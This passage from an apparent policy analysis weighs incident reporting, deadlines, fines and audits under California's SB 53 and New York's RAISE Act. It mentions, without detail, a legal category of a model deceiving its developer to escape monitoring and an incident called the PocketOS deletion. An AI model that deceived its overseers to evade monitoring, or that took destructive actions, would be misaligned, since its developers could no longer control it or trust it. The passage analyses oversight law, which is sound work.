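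Incident reports help manage runtime risk by recording what went wrong in operation, but they arrive too late to stop the action. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The four break-ins probably would not qualify, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the models deceived Anthropic to get around its controls. The PocketOS deletion would not qualify either.

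A deadline also helps only after a company has noticed an incident. Anthropic did not discover the January break-in until August, so even New York's 72-hour period would have started about seven months after the break-in. SB 53's whistleblower protections, another organisational duty, may help here, because an employee who knows that a safeguard is off can report it before anyone finds the resulting harm.

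The RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine. Neither law requires an independent audit. A developer could therefore meet both duties without letting an outside reviewer such as METR examine whether its low risk rating depends on safeguards or only on the limits of its current models.
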